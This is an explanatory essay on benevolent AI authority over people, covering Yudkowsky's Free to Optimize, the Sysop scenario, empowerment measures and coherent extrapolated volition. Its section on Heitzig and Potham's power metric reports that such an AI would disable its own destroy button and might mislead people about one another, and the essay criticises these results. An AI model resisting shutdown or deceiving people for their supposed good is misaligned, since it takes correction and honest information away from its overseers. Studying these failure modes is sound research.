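# Benevolent AI authority over human affairs, and how well the governed must understand it

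## The proposal and the first objections to it

Benevolent AI authority is a possible arrangement in which an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people, and aims at their good, holds power over the conditions of their lives. Writers on AI safety have discussed it since at least 2001. They first treated it as a design question, asking what a well-meaning machine should do with its power if engineers managed to build one. "Benevolent" here means only that the system aims at the good of the people it affects, and leaves open whether they can check or remove it. An "external authority" is an agent outside the human community that can set or change the conditions under which people live, whether or not they agree. The dispute concerns an agent that is both benevolent and an external authority.

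Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the question in his January 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. He begins with *stare decisis*, the principle that judges follow earlier decisions. He had long thought this was just reverence for the past, since engineers don't treat the designs of dead engineers as binding. He changed his mind when he learned the usual rationale, that law must above all be predictable so that people can sign contracts and choose what to do knowing the legal consequences. On this view, judges keep the legal environment stable so that people can improve their own lives within it.

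Yudkowsky then applies this idea to machines. People who live by their own strength push the future towards what they want, imperfectly, using what they understand of how their actions affect it. A helper pushes in roughly the same direction. Human helpers still leave the person a lot to do, because they cannot foresee or use every link between actions and results, and even parents cannot predict their children in fine detail. A far more intelligent helper might leave the person nothing to do. He sees two dangers in that. The help may be so strong that good outcomes no longer depend on the person's choices, as when an AI tops up someone's earnings to a target it has already picked. Or people may trust the help so completely that they stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do.

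He considers two quick fixes in the essay and adopts neither. The AI could lie about how reliable its help is, but people want to actually steer their lives, and believing that they do is not enough. It could also alter people so that they keep trying despite the help, but he would rather alter their environment than their minds.

His own suggestion is that a powerful AI might give people a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough to plan by, and otherwise leave them alone. He bases this on a comparison between gods and gravity. People will pray to anything that resembles a god, but nobody asks gravity to spare an aeroplane. They know how gravity works and that it makes no exceptions, so they learn to use it. He offers the idea only as a minimum that any rival scheme ought to match, and adds that he is "only human" and may have missed a better one. He also concedes that human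 law already fails the test of being understandable, since nobody can know all the regulations any more.

Yudkowsky gives no example of a better rule. One commenter listed problems to fix (accidental death, unwanted suffering, illness, asteroids) and would then leave people to enjoy themselves. Another compared the idea with welfare payments, and much preferred a fixed entitlement over an official who weighs each case or, worse, tries to improve the claimant.

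### The reader's reply

A reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that the plan would work for people as they are now. The improvements people want mostly involve high-level notions, which the reader called "surface abstractions", with nothing simple underneath. Injury and fairness would be examples. Rules that track such notions may be so complicated that applying them takes intelligence. An alien mind, friendly enough but acting for its own reasons, would then in effect run people's world, which would be quite different from living with something like gravity. The reader called this "buddy cthulu", after the monstrous god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. The reader tentatively suggested that the system could at least *seem* like a person, since human brains are equipped to reason about people, but granted that there might be good grounds for it not to be a person, or even to seem like one.

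One participant in the thread returned to the example of judges. A judge's thinking is vastly more complicated than Maxwell's equations, the short set of laws that describes electricity and magnetism. Yet people forecast judges quite well because they can run similar thinking in their own heads, which makes the judge's rules look simple to them. The participant conceded that beings smarter than humans would also be harder to predict this way. The reader thought that this was the original point, since people can follow a meddling god with humanlike motives, but rules from an alien mind might be simple neither in their basic form nor to humans. Another participant replied that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them, and that any system that understands humans can make it a requirement that humans can follow the rules it writes.

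That last reply is a good one if rules worth having can be short. A dispute about tax in the same thread gives some reason to doubt that they can. One commenter proposed a tax code of about a page, listing brackets and a few deductions. Another wanted each rate to apply only to the income above its threshold, because otherwise a person who earned one dollar more could owe about $2,000 more. Someone else predicted, with more than 80% confidence, that any tax system people would like to live under would run far beyond several dozen pages. The Earned Income Tax Credit, a popular American subsidy for low earners, takes several pages alone, and the code would first have to define "income". This is only a comment thread, and a very capable machine might find shorter rules than legislatures do. But stupid legislators aren't the only reason rules get long, because exceptions that make a rule fairer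 also add to its length.

### The earlier "Sysop" idea

Eight years before the essay, Yudkowsky had considered an AI that would govern much more openly. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design document, describes a "Sysop Scenario" ("Sysop" is short for "system operator") in which one AI becomes the underlying operating system of the whole Solar System. He argues that this would prevent two dangers that arise if every community has its own superintelligence. If attack is easier than defence, one of these systems will sooner or later turn aggressor and overrun every unprotected community. If defence is easier, a ruling class can torture its subjects and no outsider can break in to stop it.

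The Sysop could have great power without constantly meddling, an idea that also lies behind the later 2009 essay. In Yudkowsky's illustration, which he calls "incredibly anthropomorphic", a person who dislikes interference can do anything with the matter they control, but gets an error message if they try to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house.

The laser example also shows why the reader's objection is hard to escape. Something had to judge that this arrangement of matter was a weapon and that the house was its target, even though the refusal looks like a law of nature to the person at the controls. Yudkowsky also expected the Sysop to stop people from using a home computer to create an AI they could torment, which would require it to decide which programs can suffer. A natural law such as gravity involves no such judgments. A world can therefore seem to its inhabitants to run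 on fixed rules while a mind they do not understand decides what those rules cover.

### Whose values, what right, how much understanding

Three questions are tangled together in all this, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

One question is whose values the AI should serve. The reader's doubt concerned present-day humans "rather than what we may become". A person's values can change with time, learning or outside influence, so rules that suit their present self may frustrate their later self, or the reverse. The rules also affect what the later self will be like. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a sufficiently advanced AI to act on instructions that its programmers *would* have given for valid reasons, even if they never gave them. He later worked out a more ambitious version called extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and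 were more the person they wished to be.

Another question is whether such a system may rule at all, whatever values it serves. Yudkowsky raised this in 2001, writing that the AI would have to decide whether to use its power, and even whether to acquire it. He thought that it should. He believed that evolution gave humans their tendency to abuse power and that a designed mind need not share it, and he made his conclusion strictly conditional on this being true. He also listed "No one entity can be trusted with power" among the factual statements that would, if true, lead a friendly AI to favour many independent civilisations over a single Sysop, though many people would not consider that statement factual. Someone who objects to what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination, which is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, can accept every favourable forecast about the Sysop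 and still object to it.

What people must understand about the system is a separate question from whether it has the right to govern them. An occupying army's curfew notice may be perfectly clear, but that doesn't give the army the right to impose a curfew. Conversely, voters might properly authorise a system whose workings they don't understand.

"Understand" can mean several things. Suppose a driver gets a speeding fine, contests it in court and complains about it to a colleague. The speed limit is a *legible rule*. Legible rules are few and clear enough that an ordinary person can learn them and plan by them, and the driver can obey this one without knowing why the limit is 50 and not 60. The judge's written judgment offers *legible reasoning*, meaning the actual grounds for a decision in a form that people can follow and test. The driver may follow all of it and still be unable to predict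 how the next case will be decided. The colleague shows *predictable conduct*, which is behaviour that people can forecast correctly whether or not they understand what produces it. The driver can predict that the colleague will sigh, make the usual joke and offer a lift without having a theory of the colleague, at least until something unusual happens.

In the 2009 exchange, the comparison with gravity is a call for legible rules. The answer about judges and the reader's suggestion of a person-like interface both concern predictable conduct. Such an interface would present the system as someone with beliefs, aims and a character. It helps only if the predictions people base on it come true, which experiments can at least partly check. Legible reasoning hardly comes up in these replies, which is a little odd because the discussion started from courts, where judges explain their decisions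 in writing and a higher court can find the explanation inadequate.

### Four roles for an AI

How much people need to understand also depends on the AI's job. Yudkowsky noticed in 2001 that futurists who imagine an AI running a city's traffic will give different examples of friendly behaviour from those who imagine one running a solar system. He concluded that a friendly AI should do whatever is friendly in the job people ask it to do. The traffic example can be extended to cover four such jobs.

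An AI that only advises tells the city council which speed limits would save the most lives, and the council votes. An AI that carries out human decisions runs the traffic signals according to the council's plan. In both roles, people make the final decision. An AI that sets background conditions writes the traffic rules, and drivers go where they like within them. An AI that decides individual cases can bar a particular person from driving or close a street for the night. The last two roles become external authority once residents can no longer refuse or reverse what the system does.

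*Free to Optimize* proposes an AI that only sets background conditions. The reader feared, in effect, that it could not keep to that role, because applying complicated rules means deciding cases. The Sysop would plainly both set the conditions and decide cases. An AI with less formal authority can also exceed its role. If a council has not rejected a recommendation from its AI in ten years and no longer employs an engineer who could dispute one, the AI is an adviser mainly in name.

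As of October 2026, no AI system holds external authority in this sense. The strongest systems have a good deal of autonomy and can work through long technical tasks with little supervision, but they work inside organisations whose staff choose the tasks, set the permissions and can revoke them. An agent that oversteps its permissions escapes control for a while, but this does not give it the power to set the terms on which a population lives.

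Nobody can observe benevolent AI authority over human affairs directly. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2009 when he argued that people have little experience of care across a large gap in intelligence, and that the nearest thing to it is parents' care for their children. The existing evidence is therefore indirect. Thought experiments can isolate one feature, such as whether an outcome still depends on a person's choice, but they assume the AI's good intentions without testing them. Theories of choice address what it would mean to serve someone whose values are changing. Political and legal philosophers have long argued over when power is legitimate and what subjects must know of the law, mostly with human rulers in mind. Psychologists can measure whether people predict a machine better when it seems like a person, but their volunteers deal with weak machines for a short time and can then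 leave. Researchers can test whether a language model behaves as its character and explanations would suggest, but results from a model weaker than its examiners in many respects may not hold for one that surpasses them in every respect. Automated government is the closest case in one way, because the people affected often cannot opt out, but the software operates under human officials, and a court or a minister can switch it off.

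## Thought experiments about help that replaces choice

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky uses an example about money to make his worry about overpowering help precise. A very powerful AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250, and you go on to earn the $999,750. He asks how much of your own strength you have just lived by.

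The answer depends on what the AI would have done if you had earned some other amount. The AI in the example tops you up to its target of $1,000,000. If you earn e, its gift is $1,000,000 minus e, so your total, W, is $1,000,000 for every e up to that amount. If you work harder, the gift shrinks and W doesn't change.

Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do. Now W = 1,000,000 + e, and every dollar you earn is one you would not otherwise have had. Then he imagines an AI whose goal is for you to have exactly $1,999,750. It predicts your earnings and gives you $1,000,000, so your bank statement looks the same as it would with the first AI. But if you had earned nothing, it would have given you $1,999,750.

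| What the AI does | Its gift to you | Your total | Your total if it had foreseen you earning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gives a flat $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |
| Tops you up to exactly $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

An outcome is *counterfactually dependent* on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different outcome. Your total depends on your work in this sense only under the flat gift. Yudkowsky accepts the counterintuitive consequence that an AI that gives you 4,000 times as much money can interfere less with your life.

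### Two ways of counting, and Newcomb's problem

The essay presents the example as an argument between two views. On what might be called the bookkeeping view, you made 99.975% of the money and the AI made 0.025%. The AI gave you $250 and left, and this view holds that gift fixed, so if you had then done nothing, you would have had $250. On the policy view, your work made no difference. This view holds fixed the AI's rule, under which the gift depends on your effort, so if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the full $1,000,000.

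Yudkowsky connects this disagreement to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The predictor fills the boxes before you choose. Two-boxers argue that the contents cannot change, so taking both always brings an extra $1,000. One-boxers reply that the people who take only the opaque box are the ones who leave rich. They reason as if the prediction will match whatever they decide, even though it was made earlier.

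The AI's gift is like the opaque box because its size also depends on the AI's prediction of what you will do. A two-boxer treats the $250 as fixed and concludes that idling would leave you with $250. A one-boxer reasons that if you were going to idle, the AI would have predicted it and given you $1,000,000. Yudkowsky sympathizes with the one-boxer and the policy view.

Newcomb's problem matters less here than the essay suggests, because it arises only when the AI pays in advance. Suppose the AI instead waits until 31 December, looks at your account and makes up any shortfall. Idling then directly causes a larger payment, and on both views an idler ends up with $1,000,000. A welfare benefit that falls by one dollar for every dollar earned works the same way, and its flaw is clear without a theory of prediction. The flat gift resembles the unconditional income for all that one commenter raised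 as an alternative.

### Is it odd to care how a helper decides?

In the $1,999,750 case, two AIs give the same person the same gift, and the person does the same work and ends up with the same money. Yet on the policy view, the person has steered their own future under only one of the AIs, which can look strange. Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that a friendly AI now has to worry about the exact algorithm it uses to decide, as well as about what it does and how things turn out. This seems especially awkward for one-boxers, who usually defend their choice by saying they care only about what works.

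He answers that people sometimes care only about the result, but not always. Someone trying to cure cancer shouldn't mind whether they or the AI find the cure. Making your way in life is different, he thinks, because doing it yourself is part of what you wanted. One commenter doubted that a person who cares so little about how they got rich could care so much about how the AI settled on its gift. The commenter added that a lot still depends on you, since a worker gets a small top-up and a career, while an idler gets a large top-up and a life of leisure. This is true, and it narrows the claim. The top-up AI has taken away your influence over your wealth, but it would also need a target for how you spend your days to take away your influence over those.

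The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the same thread whether two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of what Yudkowsky calls "fun". Yudkowsky said yes, because his theory was about what is worth having, not how brains feel pleasure. So a reader who thinks only experiences matter has no reason to accept his conclusion, at least if the person never finds out about the AI's rule. The money example cannot settle that disagreement, which is much older than AI.

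For readers who do care about more than experience, another commenter removed most of the oddness by suggesting that what matters is how the AI would have acted if you had worked more or less hard, not the algorithm it used. A reply added that the difference in outcomes should also be proportionate to the difference in effort.

This is a better way to put it than Yudkowsky's, and people already judge each other this way. A student whose examiner passes everybody gets the same certificate as a student who passes under a strict one, but might reasonably feel cheated. The student's objection is that a bad paper would also have passed, whatever the examiner privately thought. The condition about commensurate outcomes also excludes some perverse arrangements. If an AI made W equal to $2,000,000 minus e, your total would depend on your work, but only because working made you poorer.

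The suggestion can be hard to apply in practice. The student can ask how the weak candidates did, but a person whose AI tailors its help to them alone may have no comparable case to look at. Another commenter raised the deeper problem that nobody can observe what would have happened. Someone has to construct it from a model of the world, and the commenter asked whose model to use.

### Losing the link and losing the will

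Yudkowsky saw two dangers in strong help, that it could break the link between choice and result and that it could remove the will to try. Either can occur without the other. Someone who doesn't know about the top-up may work as hard as ever for a total that was already guaranteed. Someone given a flat $1,000,000 keeps full influence over the total but may still see little reason to try. One commenter expected to lose all motivation simply from knowing that an AI had made the rules easier than those of independent life. The flat gift, which preserves influence best, may therefore still weaken the will to try.

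Lying about the help, the quick fix that Yudkowsky rejected, could at best restore the effort. He doubts it would do even that between humans, citing Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank, for whom pretending that no rescue would come "didn't work too well". A superintelligence might deceive people better. But even a perfect lie leaves the top-up in place, with W still at $1,000,000 whatever you do, so your choice still doesn't affect the result. The lie also gives you a false belief about your own life.

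Psychologists can test on a small scale whether help weakens effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a reading-comprehension experiment with 168 participants, 85 of whom had an AI to help them until the experimenters took it away. Everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 76% of them on average, compared with 89% for the control group, and also skipped more problems. Earlier experiments in the same paper found a similar pattern with math problems.

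The result fits Yudkowsky's concern, but his heirs stop trying because they expect the money to keep coming, whereas these participants did worse after the help had gone. They may have lost the will to persist, as the researchers think, or had less practice than the control group at solving the problems themselves. A drop over three problems is also weak evidence of what decades of dependable help would do to a person.

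### Measuring influence

Computer scientists have tried to define influence over outcomes as a quantity that a machine can calculate and protect. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the state of the world that follows. If you have four buttons, your empowerment is two bits when each opens a different door and zero when they all open the same one.

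Suppose that in the money example you could earn any of eight amounts, all below $1,000,000. The flat gift would leave you with a different total for each amount, so by this measure you would have three bits of influence over your wealth. You would have zero bits under the top-up, since every amount leads to the same total. But you would also have three bits under the perverse AI that makes you poorer for working, so the measure captures the commenter's requirement that the outcome depend on your choice, but not the requirement that the two be commensurate.

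Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied a version of the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. During training, a language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a human-written program is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. It learns to write only the predictable code and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

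Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same small model, whose suggestions were capped in length. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Participants said they preferred the trained assistant in 78% of cases. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% for the untrained version, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and these were roughly half as long. Participants may have preferred it as much because it interrupted them less as because it gave them more control. In simulations, a language model stood in for the programmer, and its success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with a more conventionally trained one.

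Predictability is a reasonable sign that a line of code is boilerplate, but a poor sign that a choice in life doesn't matter to the person making it. A devout person's refusal of a forbidden meal is entirely predictable, yet the choice is still theirs to make. The rule also becomes more intrusive as AI forecasts improve. Ellis and colleagues expect that future assistants could work out when a person would predictably take some action and take it for them. Under this rule, an AI that could forecast people as well as the one in Yudkowsky's example would leave them almost nothing to decide.

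### Power as the number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from a different idea of power, the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. A goal here is simply a set of situations that someone might want to bring about. Their measure of one person's power in a situation s is

power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

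The sum runs over all the goals g the person might have. C(g, s) is roughly the chance that they attain g from s if they try, with a discount for delay. It is raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than gambles, and Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂(1 + 1), or one bit. If they can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, each result has a chance of one half, so the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and the power is log₂(1), or zero.

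The chances come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and what they expect of others. An AI that tries to raise this quantity doesn't need to know or guess what anyone currently wants. But what it protects depends on which goals are on the list. If the list has only final sums of money, the top-up leaves you with zero bits. If it also has goals such as a year of work or a year of leisure, your power is above zero, which was the unconvinced commenter's point.

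Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a simulated human wanted to reach a square behind a locked door. The robot had no information about this goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. With only one human and one door, however, there was hardly any conflict between helping the human and leaving them alone.

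*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), by the same authors, derives a revised version from explicit axioms and proves what an AI guided by it would do in several simple situations. Such an AI would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly when they have very many. It would ask for confirmation before acting on an order. If the person errs one time in ten and is fairly patient, it would ask once. It would also commit in advance to how it will respond to people's actions, because people attain more when they can plan around its responses. This commitment is similar to the stable rules that Yudkowsky proposed.

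In a model where people have one button to pause the AI and another to destroy it, the AI disables the destroy button for most settings of the parameters. It leaves the pause button working unless it estimates that people are too likely to press one of the buttons, or that they would lose too much power without its help. This happens because the formula's measure of power, C(g, s), includes what a person can attain *with the AI's assistance*, so someone who can do almost nothing alone but nearly everything through the AI scores as very powerful. Destroying the AI would take away most of that power, so the AI has more reason to prevent its own destruction the more people depend on it.

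Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could discourage dependency by making the AI assume a small risk that it will start to act at random or even against people's power. They also note that the AI might mislead people about each other's likely behaviour if the truth would make cooperation harder. They are unsure whether such effects are bad, since the effects occur only where they raise total human power as the formula measures it. That defence is weak, because they also write that their measures almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. The ability to remove the AI seems to be one of these aspects. The formula treats it as one more attainable goal, but people may need it to correct everything else the AI gets wrong.

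### Power for one person at another's expense

The problem is harder when an AI's help for one person affects somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes to clear or block the way. They trained the assistant to help only the user, and counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence over future positions than with an assistant that acted at random.

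Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. They trained some assistants to infer the user's goal and serve it, and others to maximise the user's empowerment. The highest and lowest rates of bystander disempowerment both came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. With those abilities, the goal-serving assistant disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, and the empowerment assistant did so in 27%. The researchers suspect that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment assistant already expected random movement when it calculated the user's future, so it had less reason to interfere.

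These percentages compare the trained assistant with a random one, so they can count inaction as disempowerment. In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left the box where it was, whereas a random assistant would sometimes have moved it by luck. These bystanders were worse off than they might have been with a random assistant, but not necessarily worse off than with no assistant. The money example has the same ambiguity, since the AI's measured contribution depends on whether the baseline is an absent AI or the same AI facing an idler.

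One remedy is to include everybody in the assistant's objective. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward as a result. They weighted both people equally and acknowledged that no weighting is obviously correct.

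Heitzig and Potham choose weights that favour the least powerful. If two people each have only a choice between two options (one bit), then under one setting they recommended in 2025, no gain to one person can make up for taking away the other's choice. This protection holds only against one beneficiary at a time. With three such people, the same formula allows an AI to take away one person's choice if it gives each of the other two at least five certain options. A higher setting protects the person against larger groups, but a large enough group can still outweigh them. An AI that applies such a formula across a population is doing a large part of what governments do, because it decides whose freedom gives way to whose.

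### How far intuitions and toy models reach

The money example shows that a person can gain wealth while losing influence over how much they have, but it is a much less reliable guide to how much that influence is worth. Yudkowsky's person is already within $250 of the target, so the AI's help seems minor and refusing it would cost almost nothing. Someone who earns $12,000 a year might accept a top-up to a million without considering whether their own choices still affected the total, and it is hard to call that a mistake. Yudkowsky also assumes that the AI forecasts earnings to the dollar. If a less accurate AI paid in advance, people could still earn more than it had predicted, and their extra effort would increase the total.

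Toy models are useful for showing what an attractive principle implies. Few people would have guessed that a machine told to "maximise human power" would disable its own destroy button, and it is safer to learn this from a proof than from a real machine. Yang and colleagues' grid simulations similarly show that an assistant can harm bystanders without malice. Their percentages, though, come from a five-by-five board with boxes, where simulated people follow fixed path-planning rules and never adapt to the assistant, and they don't estimate how often a real assistant would harm bystanders.

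All the formal work must also specify whose model supplies the cases that never happened. Heitzig and Potham's design uses the AI's own model of the world and of human behaviour. They warn that training might produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model and lead the AI into wishful thinking about the people it serves. An AI with real authority could then sincerely calculate that people had plenty of power when they had very little.

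## Theories of choice for people whose values change

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure of power so that an AI could help people without knowing what they want. But an AI that arranges the conditions of people's lives will also affect what they come to want. Suppose such an AI plans a new town and can build either detached houses behind high hedges or flats around shared courtyards. The families on the waiting list like their privacy and would choose the houses. After ten years around a courtyard, many of them would enjoy the company and find a detached house lonely. The AI could build for the families as they are now or for the people they would become in the flats. Building the houses doesn't avoid the problem, because living in them would shape the families too, by keeping them as they are.

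Human planners also change people, mostly without meaning to. A far more capable planner could forecast how each design would change its residents and pick one because of the people it would produce.

### Which self should count?

Invented numbers make the choice easier to examine. A stands for the houses and B for the courtyards. The later self is a resident who has lived around a courtyard for ten years.

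| Arrangement | Worth to the present self | Worth to the later self |
|---|---|---|
| A (houses) | 10 | 2 |
| B (courtyards) | 4 | 12 |

Suppose the AI gives a weight of w, between 0 and 1, to the present self and 1 − w to the later self. A then scores 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, and B scores 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w. A scores higher only if w is greater than 0.625. With equal weights, A scores 6 and B scores 8.

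The AI might try to avoid choosing a weight by asking how satisfied people will be with whatever they get. The houses leave people unchanged, so the residents will rate their lives at 10. The courtyards turn people into their later selves, who will rate their lives at 12. The AI would therefore choose B and ignore the present self's rating of 4 for it. An AI that follows this rule can raise its score by changing people, even if the change doesn't improve them. A design that left its residents delighted with very little would beat both A and B.

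The example assumes that one scale can measure the values of both selves, which some philosophers deny. It also assumes that the AI has only these two selves to consider, whereas Yudkowsky's best-known proposal adds a third self who may never exist.

### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his *volition* is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who just hands him box A hasn't really helped him.

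In a harder case, Fred wants to kill a man called Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that he is protecting other people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, since a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Here the extrapolation corrects a motive as well as a factual mistake, and it relies on Fred's own wishes about what kind of person to be.

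The AI would do this for everybody, allowing for how people would influence one another if they had grown up further together. It would act where their extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky measures agreement by how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might cancel a minor and confused one among 60%.

He also names some quantities that should make the AI more cautious. *Spread* is uncertainty about what the extrapolated person would want, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction: you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the result would seem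 obvious only after a long education. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible. For Fred, box B is at a short distance and sparing Steve is at a medium distance.

### Why distant selves may forbid more than they command

Yudkowsky thinks that a human friend should extrapolate what Fred wants only as far as Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. Yudkowsky allows an AI to go further, but as a safeguard, distance, muddle and spread should weaken the force of "do this" much faster than that of "don't do that".

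He gives the example of an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant later selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons no one today could follow. He thinks this is a poor reason for the AI to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

A ban can have the same effect as a command. If the AI forbids every kind of housing except courtyards, it has ordered courtyards. Yudkowsky partly deals with this problem by measuring how much of the future a rule closes off. However the AI phrases the rule, it needs little agreement to rule out a small part of the possible futures, but a lot to steer everyone into a small part.

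When people's futures diverge because they haven't yet made some important decision, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If a young AI finds human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. A town planner can partly follow this advice by building some houses and some courtyards. This is harder when choosing one option rules out the others, as when a town has money for only one school.

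Yudkowsky declared the essay "already obsolete" within its own pages, after two days. He realised that he had confused the process that first works out what humanity wants, which may then replace itself with something else, with his own picture of a pleasant world to live in, including its short list of learnable rules. He decided that the rules about agreement and influence, along with the cheesecake rule, belonged to his picture of a pleasant world. He argued that programmers shouldn't necessarily build them in, because a system that needs wide agreement before it changes anything also needs wide agreement to undo the programmers' mistakes. This is a reasonable point about design, but it means that the protection most likely to reassure people today is only his guess about what the AI would choose.

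### Should the past have a veto?

Yudkowsky asks whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before letting the AI act on it. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but he expects that most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He is sure that something about a better future would horrify people today in the same way.

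But a process that nobody checks could do terrible harm if the programmers got it wrong. Yudkowsky therefore considers appointing a *Last Judge*, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the outcome and can approve or reject it but not change it, which amounts to a single bit of information. He would also let the programmers try about three definitions of volition before they had to rethink their whole approach, which gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3).

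Restricting the judge to one bit keeps the judge from designing the future, but it doesn't make the judge wiser. Yudkowsky describes a judge who sees weeping, bereaved parents, reads the learned moral philosophy that justifies their loss, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. He admits that he would not get ten out of ten such questions right.

Everyone else would know even less than the judge. Yudkowsky guessed that the running system would hurt people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, since they should invent their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for them. He was deliberately giving up what the opening section called legible reasoning. People would also be unable to tell an AI that serves their extrapolated wishes from one that has misjudged those wishes, because both will sometimes act against what people say they want.

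Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a reference site about AI alignment, restates the dilemma with ancient Greeks as the programmers. If they had written their values directly into an AI, they would have demanded glorious deaths in battle. If they had built an extrapolating AI and looked at its answer, they might have cancelled it because it lacked such deaths. If they had refused on principle to look, a design mistake might have turned their world into paperclips. The page again suggests a one-bit check. Perhaps a volunteer would do it in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information gets out.

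The later statement is much more cautious about using extrapolated volition. It reserves the idea for a team that is extremely confident it can give an AI a very complicated goal. Even such a team shouldn't try it with its first advanced AI, but perhaps with its second, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger.

It also covers the case where most people, even when extrapolated, turn out to be selfish. The project's contributors would then get an extrapolated yes-or-no vote on whether everyone's combined volition is too horrible to run. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again without the parts that would ignore everybody else if they had unchecked power. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it gives the contributors a veto in a scheme that Yudkowsky designed to give them no special say.

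In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky conceded a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes, a model parliament in which extrapolated versions of people bargain. If they cannot agree, a random person becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that this rewards malice. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99% would give up almost anything to avoid a 1% chance of that hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to build the system.

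### Knowledge that comes only with the change

The Arbital page also explains why an AI can't simply predict what people will think in a thousand years and adopt those views. The AI's own actions would affect what people come to think, and without the AI, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. So the proposal counts only some kinds of change as progress, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

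By that standard, the courtyard planner should ask what the families would choose if they knew what ten years in each kind of home was like. A case in the philosopher L. A. Paul's *The Transformative Experience* suggests that they may be unable to know this in advance. In it, you have a single chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have already done it, and they tell you it is fabulous. In a version on Oxford University Press's blog, they add that they cannot explain it to a mere human.

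Paul calls an experience *transformative* when it teaches you something you could learn in no other way and also changes what you value. If you were deciding whether to become a vampire, you couldn't weigh that life by your present values, because you don't know what it is like. People who have already become vampires do know, but they judge it by the values they have as vampires. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover the new life and become the person who lives it, whatever that turns out to involve.

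This makes the condition "if you knew more" more problematic than it was for Fred. He could learn where the diamond is without changing much, but you might have to become a vampire to learn what it is like to be one. A superintelligence could predict with great accuracy that you would be glad afterwards, but that would only confirm what your friends have already told you. Paul's own suggestion works better for a person choosing for herself than for an AI choosing for a town, since some of the families may not want to find out what the new life is like.

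### A person as a group of selves

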